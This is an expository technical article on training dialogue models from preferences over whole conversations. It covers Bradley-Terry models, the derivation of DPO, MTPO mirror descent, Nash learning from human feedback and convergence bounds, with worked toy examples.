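# Learning from preferences over whole conversations: multi-turn preference optimization for dialogue models

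## What does it mean to learn from a preference between two conversations?

A dialogue model is a language model that talks with a person over several exchanges. Developers train it first on a large body of text, then on examples of good replies, and then, in most cases, on preferences. In the preference stage, a person or another model compares two outputs and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the chosen one. The two outputs are usually single replies to the same prompt. Multi-turn preference optimization instead trains the model on comparisons of whole conversations.

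Comparing whole conversations rather than single replies matters when the value of a reply shows only later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Users normally want a direct answer, but here asking a question might be better. A rater who sees only the two candidate replies can hardly tell which is better, because that depends on how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. The paper's other example is a seller whose opening price looks too high by itself but makes sense as part of a longer bargaining plan.

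### Preferences between single replies

Learning from comparisons predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire runs. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. The modern version of the method has therefore always involved a tradeoff between the length of what people compare and the time each comparison takes.

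Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using single pieces of text instead of clips. Their labelers read a prompt and chose the best of four continuations. On a task that called for positive sentiment, people preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original model's 88% of the time. The labels were noisy, though. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons like these, compared with 25% for random guessing.

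Today a preference example usually consists of a prompt, two replies and a label showing which reply was preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One reply mentions Rayleigh scattering and which wavelengths scatter more, while the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The label marks the first reply as preferred.

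To get from labels to something a training procedure can maximise, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where}\quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

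The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to both does not change the probability.

Hidden scores are a fairly strong assumption about people. *Lecture 8* of the same course lists ways in which real preferences depart from it. They drift, they depend on framing, and with complex items they can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can reproduce such a circle. A general preference model instead gives the chance that one item beats another directly, without scores, and MTPO, the mirror-descent method of Lang and colleagues, uses a model of this kind. Christiano and colleagues kept the scores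 but assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is far better.

Fitting the scores is ordinary supervised learning. A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ the losing one. If the reward model puts the winner 3 points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.05. If it puts the winner 3 points behind, the loss is about 3.05.

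The dialogue model then learns to produce replies with high scores. In this role researchers call it a policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the conversation so far. Maximising the score alone goes badly, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what its labelers read. So the standard objective subtracts a cost for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

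$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence penalty. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety in the output. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style.

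### Deriving DPO

The classic procedure pursues this objective with reinforcement learning. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward replies that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO can be derived in four steps of algebra.

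Start by solving the objective for one prompt. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the whole expression folds into a single logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(y)}\right], \qquad \text{where}\quad g(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The denominator is the reference probability of each reply, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing by their sum, the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes them so. The expression then equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. Nothing in $Z(x)$ depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

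$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

By itself this formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write.

The second step reads the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

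Next comes the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\right] - \left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\right].$$

Both replies answer the same prompt $x$, so the partition function term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both brackets and cancels in the subtraction. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute.

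The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and uses the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose there are only two replies, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.86$, and the best policy gives the replies probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z \approx 0.62$, so $\log Z$ cancels when we subtract one log-ratio from the other, leaving the difference in rewards, which is 1. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the best policy would give the better reply a probability of more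 than 99.99%.

Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, more strongly when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the loss depends only on the margin between the two, so the winner's probability can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster. He notes that several open models of 2025, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, used DPO or a mixture containing it, and he considers DPO a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

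The partition functions in DPO cancel only when the two responses being compared follow the same prompt. Two conversations share a prompt only until their replies first differ, so multi-turn DPO has to handle the partition functions from later turns, which don't cancel.

### A conversation as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has a standard description for choices made in sequence, the Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state by a rule that may involve chance. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, fit a conversation into this mould. The state $s_t$ is everything said so far, the action $a_t$ is the model's next reply, and the environment is the user, who supplies the next message $u_{t+1}$:

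$$s_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_t), \qquad u_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The process stops when the user leaves or the matter is settled, and the reward can be zero until the end. The same scheme covers agents that use tools. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the environment is a code interpreter that runs the model's programs and returns the output.

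The probability of a whole conversation, given its opening message, is a product of factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the model's replies and $P(u_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ for the user's, and training changes only $\pi$. Two conversations can therefore start from the same prompt, contain equally good replies and end very differently because one user was patient and the other was not. Training on single replies avoids this source of variation because no user message follows the reply. This one-step case is called a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one reply and receives a score.

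Treating the conversation so far as the full state is a simplification, since the user's goals are not in the transcript. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well agents work with users, models the interaction as partially observable, with the user's goal and preferences hidden from the agent. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) keeps the ordinary Markov decision process but starts each conversation by drawing a user profile, which governs how the user behaves and is never shown to the agent. For the model, the probability of the user's next message is then an average over all the people who might have written the user's messages so far.

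### Tokens, turns and trajectories

One can treat each token a language model writes, which is a word or piece of a word, as an action. Within a reply, the next state is then just the current text plus one token. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that when a reply ends, a whole block of text from outside is added to the state at once, which makes estimates of how well the conversation is going noisier. One can instead treat each complete reply as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that this is the more natural unit for multi-turn work, because each step then matches a real response from the environment.

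Here, a turn is one complete reply by the model, and a trajectory is the whole conversation from the first prompt to the end, including everything the user or a tool returned. A turn-level preference says which of two replies to the same conversation so far is better, and a trajectory-level preference says which of two whole conversations with the same starting prompt is better. Xiong and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry model to trajectory-level preferences by giving each trajectory $\tau$ a utility $u(\tau)$ and setting the chance that $\tau^1$ beats $\tau^2$ to $\sigma(u(\tau^1)-u(\tau^2))$. A judge gives one label for the entire exchange, so the training method has to work out which turns led to that label, a task called credit assignment.

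A dataset of long conversations may contain no trajectory-level preferences. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators usually label only the reply to the final prompt. In some projects, they choose a reply at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply. Both practices produce turn-level data.

### Where the training conversations come from

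Methods also differ in when their data are generated. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps generating new samples from the current policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compare the two by the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the samples. This number is one for online training and infinite for offline training.

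Iterative training lies between them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a version in which developers first fit a preference model to existing labels. In each round, the current policy generates several replies to every prompt, the preference model selects the best and the worst, and developers train the policy on those pairs with DPO.

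The schedule has a large effect, at least for single replies. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares its replies with a baseline's. The untrained model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2%, and fully online DPO 83.1%. Refreshing the generator only every ten updates gave 81.6%, nearly all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues think the usual explanation, that a model learns more from its own current mistakes, is only part of the reason. In their controlled experiments on two small models, iterative DPO beat offline DPO even though its preference model had learned from the same data. They attribute part of the gap to this separate preference model, which judged new replies more accurately than the DPO policy did. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels continually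 during training made no difference on their simpler style tasks, although for summaries, people preferred the model trained this way 71% of the time.

Fresh data are harder to collect for dialogue because a model can write new replies to a prompt on its own but needs someone to play the user to finish a conversation. Jiang and colleagues observe that real users are generally not available inside a training loop and that it is difficult to simulate them faithfully. Companies often train in rounds on data from deployment, a pattern called batch-online. They release the current policy, log complete conversations with real users for days or weeks, retrain on that batch and release again.

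### The value of a reply in mid-conversation

If only the end of a conversation has a score, a reply in the middle needs a value from somewhere. The Q-function provides it. Take the conversation so far and fix the model's next reply. Then let the policy carry on to the end, with the user responding, over and over again. The average final result is the Q-value of that reply:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{final result} \mid \text{reply } a \text{ in state } s, \text{ then follow } \pi\big].$$

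The superscript in the Q-value marks the policy that continues the conversation, and the value depends on that policy. The same clarifying question has a high Q-value under a policy that makes good use of the user's answer and a low one under a policy that ignores it. A rater who scores replies by how helpful they look is therefore estimating something other than the Q-value. Nobody observes Q-values directly, so a method has to estimate them, for instance by generating many continuations or by fitting a model to the outcomes of logged conversations. When a conversation has no numerical result, the probability that it wins a comparison once finished can serve as the final result.

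### An example with a clarifying question

This example and its numbers are made up for illustration. A user sends an ambiguous request, and the model can either guess and answer at once or ask what the user means. A direct answer always leads to a conversation worth 3. If the model asks, the user replies with probability 0.4, which leads to a conversation worth 10, or leaves with probability 0.6, which leads to a conversation worth 0. The last column gives each conversation's probability of beating the one with the direct answer, using worth as the Bradley-Terry score.

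| First reply | What the user does | Chance | Worth | Chance of beating the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Takes the answer | 1 | 3 | 50% (a tie) |
| Clarifying question | Replies | 0.4 | 10 | σ(7) ≈ 99.9% |
| Clarifying question | Leaves | 0.6 | 0 | σ(−3) ≈ 4.7% |

The Q-value of asking is $0.4\times 10 + 0.6\times 0 = 4$, and the Q-value of answering is 3. A policy that maximises average worth asks. The comparison of whole conversations comes out the other way:

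$$P(\text{question beats direct answer}) = 0.4\,\sigma(7) + 0.6\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.400 + 0.028 \approx 0.43.$$

So the conversation with the direct answer wins about 57% of the time, although asking is worth more on average. This happens because the sigmoid is flat at the top. When the user replies, the question leads by 7 points, but a lead of 7 wins hardly more often than a lead of 3 would, so the label reflects little of the lead's size. The 0.4 chance of a reply might mean that each user replies four times in ten, or that 40% of users always reply and the rest never do. The first message doesn't give the model enough information to distinguish the two cases, and the calculation is the same for both.

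The result depends on the units. Dividing every worth by ten keeps the ranking of the outcomes the same but makes the judge much less decisive, and under the same formula the question is then favoured 52% of the time. A more decisive judge favours the question less often. A judge who always picked the conversation of higher worth would favour it in exactly 40% of comparisons, because the user replies 40% of the time.

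## How does mirror descent learn from pairs of whole conversations?

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the method of Lang and colleagues, trains a dialogue model on trajectory-level preferences, like those in the clarifying-question example. In each round, the current policy holds two separate conversations with the user or a stand-in. A preference model then estimates the probability that one conversation is preferred to the other, and training makes replies that tend to lead to preferred conversations more probable. The two copies of the policy never talk to each other, whereas SPIRAL and MARSHAL, two methods in the survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), train language models by having them play multi-turn games with one another.

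### Why look for a Nash policy?

A general preference model has no scores to average, so a policy can only be better or worse than some other policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dealt with this for single replies by treating training as a game between two policies, and Lang and colleagues extend the idea to conversations. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the chance that a conversation held by $\pi$ beats one held by $\pi'$ with the same opening prompt. The goal is

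$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The inner minimum picks the opponent that does best against $\pi$. Every policy ties with a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee itself more than half the wins. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy, called the Nash policy, does guarantee half, so no other policy beats it more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which such a policy has to mix. Three people score three outcomes, which could be three ways for a conversation to go:

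| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Conversation B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversation C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A policy that always produces A therefore loses two-thirds of its comparisons against one that always produces C. In the same way, always producing B loses to always producing A, and always producing C loses to always producing B. A policy that produces each a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the Nash policy.

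Munos and colleagues think such a mixture better reflects a divided population. In another of their examples, three equally large groups again have preferences that form a cycle. If the first group shrinks from 33.3% to 31.3% of the population and the other two grow to match, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores one reply slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximises reward gives everyone that reply. If the first group grows slightly instead, the reply that everyone gets changes. The Nash policy hardly changes, going from a third for each reply to about 34%, 34% and 31%. Finding out whom the model is talking to would still be much better than mixing, since in the table person 1 likes C best, person 2 likes B and person 3 likes A.

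### The regularised game

MTPO adds a KL penalty for each player, for the same reason as in the standard objective:

$$P_\alpha(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weight $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. Each policy incurs a penalty for its own distance from the reference, so the opponent's penalty increases the objective for $\pi$.

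The KL divergence here compares the probabilities of whole conversations, but it can be computed without a model of the user. The factors for the user's messages are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. This leaves the sum of the KL divergences at each of the model's replies, averaged over the conversations that $\pi$ produces. Lang and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one Nash policy.

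### The value of a reply against an opponent

MTPO's Q-function takes as its final result the chance of beating a conversation by an opponent $\pi'$, less the KL penalties from the current turn on. Let $h$ number the turns of a conversation, $H$ be the total, and $s_{H+1}$ be the finished conversation. Then

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(s_{H+1}\succ\pi') - \alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})[s_{h'}]\;\Big|\;s_h,a_h\Big].$$

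The value depends on two policies, since a policy has no quality apart from an opponent.

The policy $\pi$ continues from the middle of a conversation, but the opponent $\pi'$, unusually, holds its own conversation from the first turn. The cycle shows why the opponent starts there. Suppose a conversation has reached a point where it can end only as A or B. A beats B two times in three, so comparing the two continuations with each other favours A. But if the opponent usually opens differently and ends up with C, the policy should choose B, which beats C two times in three, whereas A loses to C just as often. We can't learn this by comparing continuations of the same conversation, because C is no longer reachable from there.

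Lang and colleagues then prove a value-difference lemma, which allows training to work on one turn at a time. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any opponent $\bar\pi$,

$$P_\alpha(\pi\succ\bar\pi) - P_\alpha(\pi'\succ\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta(s_h)\right],$$

$$\Delta(s) = \sum_a \big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_\alpha^{\pi,\bar\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})[s] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})[s].$$

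The left side is the difference in value between two policies over whole conversations. The right side adds up differences at single turns, along the conversations that $\pi'$ generates. The proof splits the difference in value at the first turn into two parts, one from choosing different replies at that turn and one from behaving differently afterwards. The second part is again a difference in value, one turn later, so the same split applies until the conversation ends. The global game therefore breaks up into many small problems, one for each state of the conversation.

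### The update rule

MTPO solves each small problem with mirror descent. Let $t$ count the training rounds, let $\eta_t$ be the step size, and write $Q_t$ for $Q_\alpha^{\pi_t,\pi_t}$, in which the current policy is its own opponent. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s) = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\eta_t\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a) - \alpha\eta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})[s] - (1-\alpha\eta_t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)[s].$$

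The first term rewards replies that tend to win, the second keeps the policy near the reference, and the third keeps it near the previous policy. The third term, which is the mirror-descent part, limits how far the policy moves in one round. This matters because $Q_t$ describes the current policy and goes out of date as the policy changes.

The algebra that produced DPO's best policy also solves this problem. The two KL terms combine into one, and the answer is

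$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha\eta_t}\;\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\;e^{\eta_t Q_t(s,a)}.$$

Each update takes a weighted geometric average of the reference and current policies, then multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with its Q-value. Once the policy stops changing, it satisfies $\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, which is DPO's formula with the Q-value in place of the reward.

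### One update on the clarifying question

Take the earlier example and let the policy start at the reference, asking and answering with probability 0.5 each. Its opponent is a copy of itself. Half of the opponent's conversations therefore end with the direct answer (worth 3), 20% with a question that the user answered (worth 10) and 30% with a user who left (worth 0). The policy equals the reference, so the penalties are zero and the Q-values are plain chances of winning:

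$$Q(\text{answer}) = 0.5\times 0.5 + 0.2\,\sigma(-7) + 0.3\,\sigma(3) \approx 0.536,$$

$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.5\times 0.428 + 0.5\times 0.5 \approx 0.464.$$

With a step size of 1, the new chance of asking is $e^{0.464}/(e^{0.464}+e^{0.536})\approx 0.48$. Repeating the update lowers it until it settles at about 0.33 if $\alpha=0.1$, or below 0.001 if $\alpha=0.01$.

Lang and colleagues also describe a version with a fixed reward, which they call multi-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the comparisons of finished conversations, and its score replaces the chance of winning in the Q-function. The same optimizer, with the same type of convergence guarantee, now converges to the policy with the highest reward minus penalty. If the reward model recovers the true worths, the Q-values are 4 for asking and 3 for answering, and one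 update raises the probability of asking from 0.50 to $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. With $\alpha=0.1$, that probability eventually exceeds 0.9999.

The directions of the two steps matter here, but their sizes are not comparable, because a chance of winning lies between 0 and 1 and the worths run up to 10. With the same labels and the same optimizer, one method learns to stop asking and the other learns to ask almost always.

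### Win rate or average worth?

The disagreement persists even though the Bradley-Terry model is correct in this example by construction. With single replies, it would disappear. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) includes a proof that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the same policy maximises the win rate against every opponent, however one weights the size of a win. That policy always gives the best reply. In a conversation, no policy can guarantee the best outcome, because the user decides part of it. Here, asking the question carries a 60% chance that the user leaves.

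Munos and colleagues construct a similar case by restricting the policies. Three replies have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a rule forces the policy to give the worst reply twice the probability of the best. A policy that uses only the worst and best replies averages 0.73, above the middle reply's 0.69, but the middle reply wins against it 50.5% of the time. An unpredictable user acts like such a rule, and Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can too.

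The two aims differ in how much a big win counts. According to *Preference learning made easy*, RLHF with a KL penalty maximises the average log-odds of winning instead of the average chance. Against the direct answer, a question has log-odds of +7 if the user answers it and −3 if the user abandons it. The average is $0.4\times 7-0.6\times 3=+1$, which favours asking, even though the average chance of winning is 43%, which is below 50% and so favours answering directly.

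Average worth is the better aim when results add up over many conversations, as revenue and saved working time do. In the example, always answering directly yields a value of 3 instead of the attainable 4. Rare disasters also have little effect on the win rate. A policy that ruins one conversation in a hundred loses at most one percentage point, however bad that conversation is.

The argument for using the win rate is that comparisons give little information about anything else. *Preference learning made easy* treats it as the only evaluation grounded in preference data. In the example, the labels barely determine the clarified conversation's worth of 10. With the other two worths fixed, asking has the higher average only if the clarified conversation is worth more than 7.5, which means that it loses to the direct answer in fewer than about 1 comparison in 90. Measuring such a low rate takes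 many careful labels. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and a reward model fitted to comparisons with the direct answer ignores this, it would put the clarified conversation only 2.9 points ahead of the direct answer and the abandoned one 2.3 points behind. Asking would then average 0.2 points below the direct answer. The same noise would change the win rate only from 43% to 44%.

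A fixed reward also doesn't always serve the average user better when users differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to that of the trained policy. It assumes that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with a steepness $b$ that sets how decisively people choose. For Nash learning the ratio is about $b/2$, which is the best any method can guarantee. For RLHF and DPO it is at least about $b$, and with a KL penalty it can grow exponentially in $b$ or without limit, depending on which pairs people compared. These are worst cases, and an accurate reward can do better in a particular case, as the clarifying question shows. The win rate is the safer default when the scores are guesses, but average worth is preferable when someone can measure it directly.

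### How much does the convergence guarantee promise?

In self-play, a policy can cycle instead of converging. In the table's example, C is the better choice against a policy that favours A, B is better against one that favours C, and A is better against one that favours B. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that ordinary mirror descent in such games reaches the Nash policy only on average over all rounds. For a language model, using that average would mean storing many past copies and sampling from them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, notes that getting the last policy to converge requires conservative updates.

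MTPO's pull towards the reference makes the last policy converge. With step sizes $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac{32\,H\,\mathbb{Q}^2}{\alpha^2(t+1)}, \qquad \mathbb{Q}\le\max\Big(4\alpha H\log\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}},\,1\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{Q}$ limits the size of the Q-values and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any reply.

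For a language model $\mu_{\min}$ is tiny. A 100-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.135 already has $\log(1/\text{probability})=200$, and the least likely reply is far less likely than that. Take 200 anyway, with $H=10$ turns and $\alpha=0.1$. Then $\mathbb{Q}$ can be as large as $4\times0.1\times10\times200=800$, and the bound is

$$\frac{32\times10\times800^2}{0.01\,(t+1)}\approx\frac{20\text{ billion}}{t+1}.$$

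The Nash policy must at least tie with the reference in the penalised game, and its chance of winning is at most 1, so its penalty is at most one half. Hence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 1/(2\alpha)=5$. Training starts at the reference, so the distance to the Nash policy is at most 5 before the first update. The convergence bound drops below 5 only after about 4 billion rounds, or about 256 million for a tighter version in the paper's appendix, whereas Lang and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps.

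The method can converge much faster than the bound guarantees. In the clarifying-question example, with $\alpha=0.1$ and the theorem's step sizes starting at $t=1$, ten updates close more than 98% of the gap in log-odds between the starting policy and the Nash policy. The theorem shows that the updates converge instead of cycling, provided the Q-values are exact and every state gets its own update, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a language model needs.

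### Nash-MD and the mixture variant

MTPO's single-turn ancestor is Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues. It plays against a mixture of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_t^{\alpha}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha\eta_t}.$$

Munos and colleagues tested several mixing weights on summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. Training against the fixed starting model produced a policy that beat that model 94% of the time but beat an RLHF policy only 15% of the time. Pure self-play performed about as well as RLHF. A mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model won about 60% of the time against RLHF and 59% against pure self-play. They caution that the comparison with RLHF is hard to make fair because their method uses a preference model and RLHF uses a reward model.

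The variant MTPO-τ brings the mixture to conversations. The mixture policy takes the place of $\pi_t$ both as player and as opponent in the Q-function, and the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_\pi\;\eta_t\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_\alpha^{\pi_t^\alpha,\pi_t^\alpha}(s,a)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t^\alpha)[s].$$

The mixture variant converges to the same Nash policy as MTPO and did somewhat better in Lang and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that a trained policy becomes nearly deterministic, so two of its conversations look alike and comparing them provides little to learn from, while using the mixture keeps the conversations different. The variant requires keeping a second policy in memory. Computing the geometric mixture over whole replies is also impractical, so Munos and colleagues approximated it by interpolating between the two models' scores for each next token.

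Nash-MD's bound after $T$ rounds is $8/(\alpha^2(T+1))$, which is much better than MTPO's and does not depend on $\mu_{\min}$. At $\alpha=0.1$, it drops below 5 after about 160 rounds. This advantage does not carry over to conversations, because MTPO-τ's Q-values include the penalties of later turns, each of which can be as large as $\log(1/\mu_{\min})$. With the numbers above, MTPO-τ's bound takes about 64 million rounds to drop below 5.

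### The neural version

No one can update every possible conversation separately, so Lang and colleagues approximate the rule with two neural networks. One is the policy. The other, the critic, reads the conversation so far and predicts its value, with one number per turn. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy holds two conversations from the same prompt.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on existing comparisons, gives the chance that one beats the other.
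3. The critic learns to predict these results from earlier points in the conversation.
4. The policy raises the probability of replies that did better than the critic predicted and lowers that of replies that did worse, with a KL penalty towards the reference.

A reply's advantage is its Q-value minus the critic's prediction. In the example, the starting value is 0.5, so asking has an advantage of −0.036 and answering has an advantage of +0.036. These advantages are hard to detect because the result of asking varies so much with what the user does. Against the starting policy, asking wins about 90% of the time when the user replies and about 17% when the user leaves. It therefore takes an average over hundreds of conversations to reveal a difference of a few points.

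The neural version also leaves out the term that keeps each policy close to the last one, so the convergence theorem does not cover it. Lang and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy already steadies training, though they expect that the missing term would help. They also do not train the preference model on the new conversations. Munos and colleagues give a reason why this may do less harm than it would with a reward model. When preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), a reward model's best-fitting scores depend on which replies were common in the data. If C was common, B scores well because it beats C, and A scores badly because it loses to C. A preference model compares each pair separately, so with unlimited data its output does not depend on how common each reply was.

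### Preferences at every turn

In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) keep the two-player game but assume a judgement after every turn. At turn $h$ the judge compares the two conversations so far, and each player tries to maximise its total score over all $H$ comparisons. They argue that the extra judgements show which steps went wrong, and that a conversation with a better start deserves more credit.

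Lang and colleagues' objection to judging replies before their effects are visible applies to the summed objective. Suppose a clarifying question beats a direct answer in 60% of comparisons between finished two-turn conversations, but in only 30% of those made right after the question. The question's win rates sum to 0.9 and the direct answer's to 1.1, so the objective favours the direct answer, even though the question leads to the better conversation more often. Judging every turn helps only if the judge can predict how the conversation will develop.

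Wu and colleagues offer two algorithms. The first, MPO, uses a mirror-descent update much like MTPO's. The second, OMPO, adds optimism, which means it guesses the next payoff by doubling the latest one and subtracting the previous one. Halving the error takes four times as many updates with MPO and twice as many with OMPO. Both guarantees apply to an average over rounds, not to the last policy. In small grid worlds, where exact calculation is possible, OMPO came very close to the Nash policy after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

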